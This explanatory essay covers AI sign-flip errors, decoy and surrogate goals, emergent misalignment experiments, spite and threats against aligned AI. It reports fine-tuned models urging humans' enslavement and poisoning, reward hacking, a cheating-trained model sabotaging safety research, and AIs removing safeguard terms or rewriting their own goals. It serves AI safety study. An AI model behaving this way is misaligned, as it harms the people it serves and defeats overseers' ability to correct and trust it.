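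In related discussions that year, people pointed out that an AI contains many signs, and that reversing most of them would not make it pursue the worst possible future. For example, if a website puts the most popular comments first, reversing the sorting order would put the most disliked comments at the top. But if each upvote lowered a comment's score instead, the top places would go to comments that nobody has voted on. In an AI, reversing a bonus for trying new strategies might stop it from learning. Reversing a rule that keeps its model of human values up to date might leave it with an early, mistaken version, which would make it behave more like a paperclip maximizer. A full reversal is therefore only a small part of the problem of sign errors, though the GPT-2 bug shows that a single mistake can flip more than one sign and still leave a working system.

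Anirandis came to think that developers would probably notice an obvious reversal before releasing an AI, and worried more about errors introduced after release, which tests before release cannot catch. Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on the site, had given an example in which a programmer changes the meaning of a true-or-false setting in a database but does not update all the programs that use it. An AI still learning from the database then starts to make its target as bad as possible.

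Other participants considered training more dangerous, because that is when an AI learns most and first becomes powerful enough to do harm. If an AI stops learning at its release, a change in a database can give it false information but cannot retrain it to want the opposite of its former goal. If it keeps learning, a mistake could reverse its training at any time, so its developers would need to keep checking for such mistakes for as long as people use it.

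### Keeping AI designs far from the worst outcomes

Checks reduce the chance of a sign flip. Another approach is to design an AI so that a flip would not produce anything worse than extinction. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who helped found the study of AI alignment, argues in *Separation from hyperexistential risk* (2017) that the design of an advanced AI should be far from any design that would cause an outcome worse than death. Distance here means roughly how much would have to go wrong to turn one design into the other. An AI that maximizes a quantity V is very close to one that minimizes it, because a single error separates them.

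A tempting solution is to give the AI a decoy. Its designers add a second term, W, so that its goal becomes

U = V + W

W makes the AI regard some meaningless object as the worst thing that could exist. Yudkowsky's example is a piece of paper with a particular long number written on it. Normally nobody would make such a paper, so W would have no effect. If a cosmic ray reversed the sign of U, the AI would fill the universe with these papers, which would be no worse than filling it with paperclips. Anyone who wanted to threaten the AI would also threaten to make the papers rather than to torture.

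This works only if printing papers lowers U more than torture does for the same resources. If each unit of resources spent on torture lowers V by *a*, and each unit spent on printing papers lowers W by *b*, then an AI that minimizes U will print papers only if *b* is greater than *a*.

Yudkowsky thinks the decoy would fail because an AI that can change its own design would remove it. Suppose such an AI is still working correctly and is choosing a goal for its successor, whose sign has a small probability *ε* of flipping. If the successor has W and flips, it will spend its resources *R* on papers, so the expected loss is *ε* × *b* × *R*. If it has no W and flips, it will spend them on torture, so the expected loss is *ε* × *a* × *R*. Because *b* is greater than *a*, the AI judges papers the greater danger and leaves W out. It would still include V, since a successor without V would not work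 towards a good future. It loses nothing by dropping W, because the papers would never exist if W did not single them out.

Yudkowsky suggests an amendment in which the designers choose an event that people do not care about but that would otherwise happen at least once. An invented example is pebbles falling into some rare pattern on a beach. A successor with W would prevent the event, so the AI would have a reason to keep W. The designers would need to choose the weights carefully, so that the AI made a small effort to prevent the event without neglecting everything else.

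The amendment gives the AI a reason to keep W, but the reason may not be strong enough. Keeping W increases the expected loss from a flip by *ε* × (*b* − *a*) × *R*, so the AI will keep it only if preventing a few natural events is worth more than that increase. Since *R* could include the resources of many galaxies, this would require *b* to be only slightly greater than *a*, or a flip to be extraordinarily unlikely. The AI might also find a way to prevent the event permanently and then remove W.

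Anirandis noticed a further weakness. If an error reverses V but leaves W alone, the AI will try to produce the worst future for humans while avoiding the decoy. The same comment discusses an alternative from the researcher Stuart Armstrong, in which V ranges from 0 to 1 and X is a trivial feature of the world that the AI can easily set to 1 or −1. The AI's goal is to maximize X × V, so it does best by setting X to 1 and making V as high as possible. If an error makes it minimize the product instead, it does best by setting X to −1 and still making V as high as possible. V must never be negative, or the AI could get a high score by combining X = −1 with a terrible future. The AI must also remain able to change X, because if the goal flipped after X was fixed at 1, the AI would make V as low as possible.

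| What the AI does | If an error reverses the whole goal | If an error reverses something inside V |
|---|---|---|
| Maximizes V | It produces the worst future by human standards | It may produce a terrible future |
| Maximizes V + W | It makes worthless papers | The decoy gives no protection |
| Maximizes X × V, with V from 0 to 1 | It produces a good future with X set to −1 | The trick gives no protection |
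| Carries out a limited task and avoids side effects | It may fail at the task or cause great destruction | This cannot happen, because the AI contains no V |

The last row is Yudkowsky's preferred solution for the first generation of advanced AI. He recommends an AI that performs specific tasks and contains no complete description of human values, especially not the parts that identify fates worse than death. It would avoid affecting the world in ways its operators hadn't approved. If an error reversed its goal, it might cause enormous damage and even kill everyone. But it would have no information marking torture as worse than other kinds of damage, so it would have no reason to aim at torture.

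Yudkowsky thinks designers can keep a useful AI further from causing fates worse than death than from causing ordinary extinction. An AI powerful enough to save the world is necessarily close to one that could destroy it. He compares this to how a calculator that adds 17 and 17 correctly is very close in design to one that gives −34, a problem engineers deal with by preventing errors. Most simple goals would lead a powerful AI to kill everyone, so designers cannot stay far away from all of them. Far fewer goals lead to fates worse than death, because an AI has to pursue those fates specifically, or at least identify them. Designers can therefore try to prevent errors and also keep the design far enough away that a single error would not be enough to cause such a fate.

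An early AI therefore should not try to learn human values in general. An AI with the goal "learn everything that humans value, then pursue it" might not contain V at first, but it would have what it needed to work out V and, from V, the worst future. Yudkowsky makes a possible exception for an AI that learns from examples labeled by people, if the labelers put death and everything worse into a single "bad" category. The AI would then learn to avoid all of these outcomes without learning which was worst.

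The GPT-2 researchers singled out offensive text for especially low ratings. If they had used a single category for everything undesirable, the reversed model might have written a mixture of gloomy, dull and offensive passages. But they would have lost some control over the normal model, because people usually want an AI to avoid the worst mistakes most carefully.

### Limited tasks and safer failures

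Yudkowsky later repeated the principle in his story *mad investor chaos and the woman of asmodeus*, in which a civilization has plans for a limited AI that it could build in an emergency. The Alignment Forum post *Corrigibility at some small length by dath ilan* reproduces the civilization's design rules, which *Jan Kulveit's corrigibility thoughts distilled* traces to the story. One rule is to keep the AI's design away from anything that could work directly against its operators' true values, because an AI that maximizes those values would already have the knowledge to minimize them and "lacks only the putative desire" to do so.

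Several of the other rules would make a reversed goal less dangerous. The AI should have a task with clear limits, such as filling a cauldron, and should stop when it finds an adequate solution. If this goal were reversed, the AI would try to keep the cauldron empty, which could be a serious problem, but it would have no reason to create miserable minds. The AI should also score outcomes only from 0 to 1, with ordinary successes and failures covering most of that range, so that it can't rate any outcome as vastly worse than a failed task. It should let people switch it off, and any machines it builds should have off-switches too.

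These rules are hard to turn into working software. An AI that must have as little effect on the world as possible might try to freeze the universe in its present state. If told to cure a patient's cancer, it might make sure the patient died afterwards, so that the cure changed nothing else. The civilization in the story would build such an AI only in an emergency, because it considers even a limited one extremely dangerous.

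Gloor (2016), in *Suffering-focused AI safety*, reached a similar position from a concern about suffering. He argues that people who want to prevent suffering should work on fail-safe measures, which would make an AI cause less suffering if its makers lost control of it. A good future requires the right people to build the AI, know what values to give it, succeed in giving it those values and avoid many other mistakes. Avoiding the worst futures may be easier because it does not require all of this to go right. Gloor credits Tomasik with the central idea.

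Gloor first proposes that researchers should start with the mistakes that would have the worst consequences, so that later progress in alignment does not lead to a terrible near miss. For example, they could compare an AI that follows a written list of values with one that works out what people would want after reflection, and ask what would happen if each method failed at its weakest point. Gloor also asks whether corrigibility, meaning that an AI allows people to correct it or switch it off, would reduce the risk of astronomical suffering. He leaves the question open, but the GPT-2 incident suggests one way it could help, since a person who notices a reversed goal can do something about it only if the AI can still be stopped.

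Gloor also proposes giving an AI a backup goal that is simpler, less ambitious and less likely to have terrible results. The AI would switch to it if its main goal failed certain safety tests. People with different values would have to agree on the tests, and the switch would have to happen at the right time. A sign error that reversed the main goal might also reverse the tests. The backup would be more reliable if a separate system ran them, much as separate teams could check the original goal.

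Gloor also suggests that researchers test early AI systems with a harmless "dummy goal". The goal should be easy to program and interesting enough to measure progress, but lead to a tolerable outcome if the AI unexpectedly became extremely powerful. This would protect against suffering even if the researchers thought such a jump very unlikely and took few other precautions. He believes that people with almost any values could support fail-safe measures, or at least would not object to them. But he warns against speeding up the development of AI in the process, especially of kinds that are hard to control.

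### Present practice

AI companies have not followed Yudkowsky's advice to keep general human values out of early systems. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Model Spec as the company's formal framework for how its models should behave. Under the Spec's chain of command, OpenAI's rules take priority over developers' instructions, which take priority over users' instructions. Models should also consider the intention behind an instruction, not only its literal wording.

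Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, describes in detail the character and ethical values that the company hopes Claude will have. Anthropic asks Claude to prioritize not undermining human oversight of AI above those values. This resembles the corrigibility that Gloor and Yudkowsky discuss, but Anthropic combines it with broad moral values instead of replacing them with it.

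Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, disagrees with this approach. In an interview with Wilbin, he argued that an advanced AI should have no values of its own about how the world should be, and should instead defer entirely to its human operators, accept changes to its design and be indifferent to being switched off. He said no AI company is working on this strategy. Harms expects any broader values, even good ones, to become distorted as an AI improves itself and eventually lead to a violent takeover, which worries him more than a sign flip.

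Harms's design would not fully satisfy Yudkowsky's principle either. An AI that does whatever its operators want needs to understand something of what they want, and the more general that understanding is, the more it reveals about what they fear. Reversing the goal "do what these people want" might lead an AI to find out what they want least, whereas reversing "fill this cauldron" would give it no information about torture. OpenAI's attention to intent has the same weakness, because its models have to work out what people want whenever instructions are unclear.

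Developers of today's language models probably can't follow the principle in its strict form. Yudkowsky wanted an AI without the information needed to identify fates worse than death. Language models learn from human writing that includes histories of torture, descriptions of hell and moral arguments, so they would have that information even if no company had ever written a constitution. Developers could remove some of this material, but a model with no information about cruelty would be bad at recognizing it and refusing to help with it.

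A weaker version of the principle is still possible. An AI can know what people dread without having a goal that refers to it, and developers have some control over the goal. They can give AI systems limited tasks, keep information about which disasters are worst out of the reward model, and let both people and independent software stop a training run. They can also check that a code change has not reversed the reward before they start a long run, and repeat the check whenever a deployed system learns something new. Developers can do all this without abandoning broad values altogether, but they have to accept an AI that is less able to choose the lesser of two evils. For example, an AI that puts a painless death and endless torture in the same category has no reason to prefer the death when it can prevent only one of them.

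Current models may be safer from sign errors than the AI in SignFlip, whose developers stored human values as a single function with a plus sign in front. Training spreads whatever values a current model acquires across billions of numbers, so a cosmic ray that changed one number would be very unlikely to turn the model's values into their exact opposite. A mistake in training is a more serious possibility, because training can change all of those numbers together. How easily such a mistake could reverse a model's values depends on how closely its good and bad traits are connected, which researchers have begun to study by training language models on narrow kinds of bad behaviour.

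## What experiments on language models show about reversed values

Researchers test how closely a model's good and bad traits are connected by taking a model already trained to be helpful and honest, training it a little more on one kind of bad behaviour, and then asking it about other subjects. If only the trained behaviour changes, the model's traits are largely separate. If the model also behaves badly on the other subjects, its usual character was probably only a small change away from a bad version.

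In early 2025 researchers found that training a language model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour can make it behave badly across unrelated topics, an effect they named emergent misalignment.

### The insecure-code experiment

Jan Betley, Owain Evans and their colleagues discovered the effect by accident while studying how well language models can describe their own habits, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil*. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o and several other models (that is, trained the finished models a little further) on 6,000 examples. In each example, a user asks for simple code and the assistant supplies code with a security hole without mentioning it. GPT-4o then rated the security of its own code at 15 out of 100. When the researchers asked it to rate its alignment, it gave itself 40, so they began asking about things other than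 code.

The model answered that AIs should enslave humans. When a user said she had had enough of her husband, it suggested muffins laced with antifreeze. But it could give both a kind answer and a murderous one to the same question. 20% of its answers were misaligned on a selected set of questions, and 5.9% on a larger set. Ordinary GPT-4o almost never gave such answers. The version of the study that *Nature* published in January 2026 reports rates of up to 50%, according to the abstract on the Center on Long-Term Risk's website.

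Evans (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, a talk to other researchers, described several comparisons that help to explain the effect.

| Training examples | Behaviour afterwards |
|---|---|
| Insecure code, with no warning to the user | Some malicious answers on unrelated subjects |
| Secure code | No malicious answers |
| The same insecure code, but the user asks for it and gives a reason | Almost no malicious answers |
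| Agreeing to harmful requests | The model helps with harmful requests but is rarely malicious otherwise |
| Insecure code only when a trigger appears in the request | Malicious answers only when the trigger appears |
| Number sequences with sinister associations | Malicious answers, if the question resembles the training examples |

The model that learned to write insecure code on request was trained on the same code as the model that became malicious, so the code alone can't explain the change. In the first model's training examples, a helpful assistant would write that code, while in the malicious model's examples, a treacherous one would. The malicious model still refused most harmful requests, which a model with completely reversed values would not do.

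To make the number sequences, the researchers told a model to be evil and asked it for random-looking numbers. The sequences included numbers such as 666 and 911. The researchers then trained another model on the sequences, without the instruction to be evil. When asked how to make a quick buck, the second model replied, "Scam, steal, lie, cheat, manipulate."

Training examples can cause the effect without containing anything harmful. The Center on Long-Term Risk lists an experiment in which GPT-4.1 learned only to express unpopular tastes in subjects such as music and architecture, and then gave misaligned answers 15.9% of the time. In an interview with Qureshi (2026), Evans described training a model on 90 facts about a person's life, such as a favourite soup and composer, that were each harmless but together fitted Adolf Hitler. The model began to call itself Hitler and express his political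 views, although none of the examples concerned politics.

### Whether alignment training is to blame

These results would support the alignment claim most directly if training a model to be good made a bad version available. Some people suspected that the results were an example of the Waluigi effect, an older hypothesis named after Luigi's rival in Nintendo's games. It holds that a model that has learned which traits to show has also learned which to avoid, and can easily swap one set for the other.

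Evans's team tested this on base models, which have learned to predict text but have had no training in good behaviour. After the insecure-code training, base models answer almost any question with code, so the team made the questions look like coding tasks. In this format, base models gave more misaligned answers than models already trained as assistants.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) compared ordinary models with versions that had never learned to refuse harmful requests in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. Safety training made no meaningful difference to how misaligned GPT-4o became when they fine-tuned it on examples of bad advice. But when they rewarded o3-mini for giving bad advice, the version without safety training became substantially more misaligned than the ordinary one.

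Earlier training in good behaviour doesn't reliably protect a model either. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) compares four models trained on different mixtures of text. The one trained on more material about well-behaved AI behaved better at first, but all four became misaligned after fine-tuning on each of three sets of bad examples. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) reports that training a small OpenAI model to follow written principles produced no flagrant misalignment, but the share of answers with subtler problems rose from 1% to between 15% and 40.5%, depending on how the principles were written. Some of these answers were merely politically sensitive.

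The malicious character therefore seems to come mainly from human writing, which is full of villains, and a company that did no alignment work would still have it in its models. This counts against the idea that alignment work creates the dangerous opposite of the values it aims for. It also changes the comparison with a paperclip maximizer, which has no human values to reverse, because developers train AI on human writing to make it capable, and that training makes cruelty possible before alignment work begins.

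### The toxic persona

Wang and colleagues also looked for the change inside GPT-4o. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's internal activity into features, many of which respond to a recognizable kind of text. Out of 2.1 million features, they took the 1,000 whose activity rose most after training on bad advice. They then changed the model's activity directly, one feature at a time:

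*h*′ = *h* + *αd*

Here *h* is the activity at a middle layer of the model, *d* is the direction that represents the feature, and *α* is the strength of the change. A feature helps cause the misbehaviour if a positive *α* makes a normal model misbehave and a negative *α* makes a misaligned model behave. The researchers studied the ten features with the strongest effects.

The most powerful of these features responds to quotations from morally questionable characters, and the researchers called it the toxic persona. A persona is a set of correlated traits that a language model can take on as a character. Strengthening this feature raised GPT-4o's rate of misaligned answers from 0 to 57%, and weakening it suppressed misalignment in the models trained on bad advice. Several of the other features are related to sarcasm.

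Here, as in Tomasik's SignFlip, the sign of a single number separates a better-behaved model from a worse one. But *d* represents only one kind of character, not everything the model values. The toxic persona made GPT-4o recommend crimes but didn't make it get facts wrong, and the model's answers read like those of a comically evil character.

Wang and colleagues think that a model learns many characters from human writing and that training on bad advice strengthens those likely to give it. Evans offers a similar explanation, which a little arithmetic can illustrate. Suppose the odds that the assistant is malicious start at one to a million, and that each piece of insecure code is twice as likely to come from a malicious assistant as from a good one. After 20 examples the odds are about even, because 2²⁰ is roughly a million. An assistant that is treacherous about code and kind about everything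 else would explain the examples equally well, but such characters are rare in human writing, so it starts with much lower odds. (Training does not literally carry out this calculation, and Evans says nobody has a full explanation.)

One of OpenAI's experiments closely resembles the bug that reversed GPT-2's reward. The researchers trained some copies of o3-mini with an automatic grader that rewarded accurate answers, and others with one that rewarded inaccurate answers. The models trained with the second grader also gave misaligned answers on subjects it didn't grade. A grader gives the models only a score, with no examples of malicious writing to copy, which suggests that they already contained the character they adopted. Their written reasoning occasionally referred to a "bad boy persona". The models also became less coherent as the reversed training went on, so the researchers measured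 misalignment at earlier stages.

### How lasting the change is

Wang and colleagues found that they could quickly reverse the misalignment. Training on 120 examples of secure code reduced the rate of misaligned answers from a GPT-4o model from 17.7% to 0.1%. Training on correct health advice instead reduced it to 0.5%, but left the model more likely to write insecure code than training on secure code did.

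Later work casts doubt on how much such a cure achieves. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) also reports almost immediate recovery at first, but attributes most of it to a difference in length between the good and bad training answers. When the answers were equal in length, models could go through repeated cycles of misalignment and recovery. The paper also describes emergent misalignment as more brittle than earlier studies implied, because small details of the training examples can change the result.

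Evans told Qureshi that corrective training can also hide misalignment instead of removing it. His team trained a model on ordinary recipes mixed with a few seafood recipes that contained poison. When asked how to make money quickly, the model suggested freelancing, but when asked how to do so in the maritime industry, it suggested stealing cargo from ships. Tests without questions about the sea would have missed the problem. Tests could also miss cruelty that a model showed only in situations they did not cover, such as having great power.

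Some models are much more vulnerable than others. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) finds a consistent effect in only 2 of 12 open models, both very large. Stopping the training early avoided the problem in most cases and sacrificed less than a tenth of the performance on the intended task. Size does not fully explain the difference. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) compares eight open-weight models and finds that the two newest, Gemma 4-31B and Qwen3.8-27B, are the least susceptible, but it finds no steady improvement from older models to newer ones. We can't infer much from either result about the most capable commercial systems. Evans said that bigger models do not seem to be immune and that their misalignment can do more practical harm.

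### Inoculation prompting

A different approach is to prevent the bad character from spreading. In inoculation prompting, developers add an instruction to the training examples that asks for the bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, and leave it out when people use the model. Training changes a model only as much as needed to make the examples likely. If the instruction already makes insecure code likely, training does less to turn the model into an assistant that writes it unprompted.

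Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, first tried this in a harmless case by training a model on answers that were always in Spanish and in capital letters, with an added instruction to speak Spanish. When tested without the instruction, the model wrote in English but still in capitals. The method also reduced emergent misalignment. In the earlier comparison, the model stayed well behaved when users asked for insecure code because their requests worked as an inoculation.

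Wichers and colleagues (2025), in a separate paper with the same main title, found that the method works better when the instruction is better at producing the bad behaviour before training. Such an instruction can be hard to find, because well-behaved models often refuse to behave badly. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports that direct requests for bad behaviour often failed and that asking the model to play "a villainous and wicked advisor" worked better. Its method replaces the instruction with a removable set of extra weights that already has the bad trait. In nine experiments, these adapters offered some better compromises than earlier methods between keeping the good traits and suppressing the bad ones, but none was best at both.

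Anthropic has used inoculation prompting against a more realistic problem. Its researchers had found that a model became more broadly misaligned after learning to cheat on coding tasks. The Center on Long-Term Risk reports that inoculation prompting was effective against the broader misalignment.

The main weakness of inoculation is that instructions resembling the original one can still bring out the bad behaviour. In *Don't Inoculate Everything*, Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026) reduced this problem by pairing examples they were confident were safe with ordinary instructions. Having 5% of the examples be safe was enough if the model saw them often. Inoculation therefore makes a model less likely to adopt a malicious character by default, but the model can still play that character.

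### Two readings of the same results

Many people find these results encouraging because, if writing bad code goes together with praising Nazis, good traits may go together too, and developers would not have to teach each one separately. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues tested this at OpenAI in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*. They devoted 5% of a model's training to rewarding traits such as honesty and fairness. The model did better than one with ordinary training on 44 of 53 other tests of alignment and related qualities, and its scores across all 53 were 9.1 percentage points higher on average. Even when the added training was only about health, the model cheated less on coding tasks.

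The worrying interpretation is that traits that occur together can also be reversed together. If a model's virtues all come from a single underlying character, one error might be enough to make it thoroughly bad, rather than the many independent errors it would take if the virtues were separate. On this view, the success of Jagadeesh and colleagues makes a sign error more dangerous, because reversing their reward would train a model to be dishonest, unfair and bad in a dozen other ways at once.

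Their results also give some evidence against this worry. When both models were then trained on inaccurate or unsafe medical answers, the one with the added training got worse by less than the ordinary one. If good character simply made a model easier to reverse, the model with the added training should have got worse by more. But the researchers tested resistance to bad examples in one field, not to a reversal of the whole reward.

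Both readings also depend on how closely the traits are linked, and the link may be weak. Across OpenAI's models, scores on different alignment tests had an average correlation of about 0.11, where 1 would mean that the tests ranked the models identically. Berg and Lulla (2026), in *Exploitation Without Deception*, strengthened three features linked to manipulation and rule-breaking in an open model, Llama-3.3-70B. On a five-point scale, its callousness rose from 1.77 to 3.73 and its enjoyment of others' suffering from 1.25 to 2.33, but its willingness to deceive did not change. These scores come from questionnaires and imaginary situations, with only five trials in each condition, but they suggest that a model can become crueller without becoming worse in every way.

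A partial reversal of values does not necessarily carry less suffering risk than a complete one. Llama kept most of its ability to understand people's feelings but showed less concern for them. A powerful AI that was cruel but honest and competent could cause more suffering than one that was bad at everything.

In *What about the experimental result suggesting good behaviors correlate?*, on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares reject most of the hopeful reading. They call the finding a minor positive update and give two reasons why it matters little for AI far more capable than humans. First, they doubt that the "goodness" inside a model is real goodness. It might, for instance, give too much weight to social consensus, and a superintelligence that pursued it to the limit would probably produce a bad future. Second, a model can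 have a concept of goodness without being driven by it. Present models easily switch between characters, and the machinery that chooses among those characters is what matters.

The same arguments apply to a model's concept of evil. That concept may be inaccurate, and a model that can play a villain may not have a villain's aims. But inaccuracy offers less protection here, because a model with only a crude idea of cruelty might still create vast numbers of suffering minds.

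The misaligned models in these experiments are a long way from trying to cause as much suffering as possible. OpenAI's tests count advice to sell counterfeit goods as misaligned, as well as threats against humanity. The characters that models imitate mostly want power, money or revenge, and hardly any want to maximise suffering. An AI that gave misaligned answers one time in five would also struggle to carry out a plan lasting centuries. But the misbehaviour goes beyond talk. Evans told Qureshi that the model that had learned to cheat tried to sabotage a real safety research project when Anthropic let it work on one.

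### Malicious characters and suffering risk

The Center on Long-Term Risk studies these experiments because it is mainly concerned with AI that would create suffering deliberately. Its *Model Persona Research Agenda* argues that people should prefer an indifferent misaligned AI to a malicious one. An indifferent AI might kill everyone, but a powerful AI with a sadistic character could produce a future "significantly worse than destruction of all value". The traits that most worry the group are sadism, spitefulness and punitiveness.

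In a longer version of the argument, the Center on Long-Term Risk describes the work as a bet that the first powerful AI systems will resemble today's. It concedes that very capable AI may have a character unlike any human's, or that intensive training may produce certain traits whatever character a model starts with.

Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton, in *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful*, define a spiteful agent as one that is motivated, at least under some conditions, to frustrate the preferences of others for its own sake. Spite can be aimed at everyone, at a particular group or at those who have done wrong. They describe four ways in which an AI might acquire it:

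- A reputation for spite makes others give in, so training rewards it.
- Harming others is itself a way to score well, as in many competitive games.
- The AI copies spite from people, who often take revenge even when they gain nothing.
- The AI learns to punish for good reasons and then does it in situations where those reasons don't apply.

They also describe how a passing tendency could become permanent. An AI may start with a loose collection of motives that later settle into a definite goal, which it then protects from change. If so, the inconsistency of today's misaligned models would be less reassuring, because training might make one of their characters stable.

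Competitive games are a simple case. In a two-player constant-sum game, the payoffs *u*₁ and *u*₂ always add up to the same amount *c*:

*u*₁ = *c* − *u*₂

In a zero-sum game, a player can maximize its own payoff only by minimizing its opponent's, so an AI with the goal of winning will play identically to one with the goal of making its opponent lose. Training therefore rewards both equally, and their behavior would differ only later, in situations where both sides could gain. Macé and colleagues suggest replacing such games with tasks that teach the same skills, and judging AI systems on their own results instead of on whether they beat others.

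In December 2025 the Center on Long-Term Risk reported that it had investigated whether training on constant-sum games leads to spite more generally, but had not yet published the work. A year later its list of publications still included no results from it. The center's *Summer Update 2026* (2026) announces a narrower focus on malevolent characters and says a new agenda will follow.

The closest published result is in *Narrow RL Induces Broad Behavior Changes in LLMs*, by Jiao, Kozlowski and James Evans. They rewarded a model for its own payoff in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player can gain by betraying the other but both do better if both cooperate. The model played against a cooperative opponent and learned to betray it. It then behaved more selfishly in other tasks, including one in which a player decides how to split money with someone else.

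However, a player that keeps the money is only being selfish. A spiteful player would give up some of its own money to leave the other with less. Even if a model did pay to harm others, its motive would be hard to judge, because Macé and colleagues want an AI to punish uncooperative behaviour sometimes, and a single punishment looks the same whether it is meant to deter or to hurt.

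## Threats made against an AI that shares human values

Even an AI without spite might cause suffering on purpose to carry out a threat. In Gloor's scenario, a hostile AI makes such a threat because it hopes to make an AI with human values surrender its resources. Yudkowsky makes a similar point about an AI that shares its makers' values but may have no protection against extortion. The most effective threat against such an AI is to create the worst possible future by human standards.

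The argument has three premises:

- A rival can gain by threatening something only if its target cares about that thing.
- An AI that shares human values cares about suffering, but a paperclip maximizer does not.
- Rivals carry out some of their threats.

If all three are true, alignment can create a new motive for causing suffering. This danger arises when alignment succeeds, unlike near misses and sign flips, which are failures of alignment. The rival would cause the suffering, and the aligned AI would try to prevent it.

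The argument also requires a world with several powerful agents, because nobody could threaten an AI that controlled everything within reach. The rival could be another AI on Earth, perhaps from a competing company or country, or an alien civilization that an AI from Earth met in space. It would need to understand human values well enough to choose its threat, and it would have to want something the aligned AI had. A hostile AI would probably gain little by threatening humans who had no powerful AI on their side, since it could simply take most of what they had.

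### When a threat pays

Suppose a rival demands resources worth 10 units and threatens to create suffering that the aligned AI considers as bad as losing 100 units. The rival would lose 2 units by creating the suffering.

| What happens | Rival's payoff | Aligned AI's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| The rival makes no threat | 0 | 0 |
| The AI gives in | 10 | −10 |
| The AI refuses and the rival backs down | 0 | 0 |
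| The AI refuses and the rival carries out the threat | −2 | −100 |

If the AI gives in with probability *q*, and the rival always carries out its threat when the AI refuses, then

rival's expected gain = 10*q* − 2(1 − *q*) = 12*q* − 2

The rival can expect to gain from the threat if *q*, the probability that the AI gives in, is greater than one in six. A paperclip maximizer would ignore a threat of torture, so *q* would be 0 and the rival would expect to lose 2 units. An aligned AI that was sure the rival would carry out the threat would have a reason to give in, because it would rather lose 10 units than 100.

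If the rival knew that the aligned AI would never give in, it would have no motive to threaten it. The rival would expect to lose 2 units, just as it would against the paperclip maximizer, and the AI could go on caring about suffering. But the rival can also bind itself in advance, for example by building a machine that will carry out the threat automatically. It has a reason to do this because it would otherwise normally back down once the AI refused, since carrying out the threat would lose it 2 units and gain it nothing. The AI's policy prevents this only if the rival learns of the policy before binding itself.

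The rival must also believe that the AI will follow the policy. Suppose the AI will never give in, but the rival thinks there is a 20% chance that it will. The rival then expects to gain 0.4 units, so it makes the threat and carries it out when the AI refuses. The AI loses 100 units because of the rival's mistake.

Two agents can also bind themselves before either knows what the other has done. DiGiovanni, in *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, describes two AIs that can each build a successor with an unchangeable demand for 60% of some resource. If verifying the other's commitment takes time, both may lock in the demand before learning that their demands add up to 120%. Each could promise to lower its demand if the other has made an incompatible one. But the other might exploit that promise by demanding more, so each has a reason to stay inflexible.

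Refusing to give in to threats could also backfire. Baumann points out in *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* that a policy of never giving in makes threateners worse off, so they might punish an AI for adopting it, to discourage others from doing the same. The punishment would target whatever the AI really cared about. Baumann does not consider this decisive, and thinks strong commitments against giving in might still be valuable. An AI might even make such a commitment without its makers' help. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) suggest in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* that an advanced AI might change its own goals to become better at resisting blackmail or at blackmailing others.

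### Surrogate goals

A surrogate goal is an extra goal that designers give an AI so that rivals will threaten something harmless instead of what its makers care about. Caspar Oesterheld proposed the idea in 2016, and Baumann named it in 2017, according to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*. Yudkowsky's decoy term uses the same principle, though he considered it mainly as a protection against sign flips.

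*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Bob, a business owner who lets an AI agent make decisions for him. A competitor, Alice, threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking Bob's business unless he leaves the local market. Bob could instruct his agent to care as much about Alice burning $100 of her own money as about the advertisements. Alice could then threaten to burn the money instead, which would cost her the same and be just as likely to work. If the agent refused and she carried out the threat, Bob would lose nothing.

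In the payoff example, suppose the aligned AI gives in to half of all threats. Against a threat of torture, it loses 55 units on average (half of 10 plus half of 100). Against a threat to its surrogate goal that takes the rival as many resources to carry out, it loses only 5 by its makers' values. The rival expects to gain 4 units in both cases, so it has no reason to object to the surrogate goal. The AI still loses resources to extortion, but nobody suffers when it refuses.

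For this to work, the AI must take threats against the surrogate goal exactly as seriously as threats against its actual values. Rivals would go back to threatening torture if it took them less seriously, and could exploit it more easily if it took them more seriously. Rivals must also believe that the AI cares about the surrogate goal, which is hard to show. In *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals*, Baumann notes that observers learn what an agent values largely by watching what it does, but an AI should not waste resources on a meaningless goal when nobody is threatening it. He suggests that developers could instead make an AI's goals open to inspection.

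A rival may also know more than the AI about the consequences it would face for carrying out a threat, such as how badly other parties would react to torture. *Surrogate goals and private information* (Baumann, 2019) models this problem mathematically. To illustrate it with the payoff example, suppose the rival would lose only 1 unit by carrying out torture, instead of 2. It would then expect to gain 4.5 units by threatening torture and 4 by threatening the surrogate goal, so it would threaten torture. The AI could prevent this by giving in to surrogate threats about 55% of the time instead of 50%. It would lose an extra half a unit per threat, which is worthwhile, but it might not know how much more often it had to give in. Giving in too often would attract more extortion.

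Further problems arise when many agents have surrogate goals. Baumann imagines a woman, also called Alice, who decides to dread the creation of a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 cm across, so that people will threaten to make the sphere rather than to kill her. If her relatives choose different surrogate goals, a rival can still pressure the whole family at once by threatening her life, whereas a threat to make the sphere would pressure only Alice.

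The AI might also delete its surrogate goal, as Yudkowsky expected it would delete the decoy. Baumann replies that designers could make the AI value keeping the goal, but admits it is unclear how to do this without blocking useful changes. Alternatively, an AI that always followed the best policy it could have chosen in advance would take surrogate threats seriously without needing a new goal.

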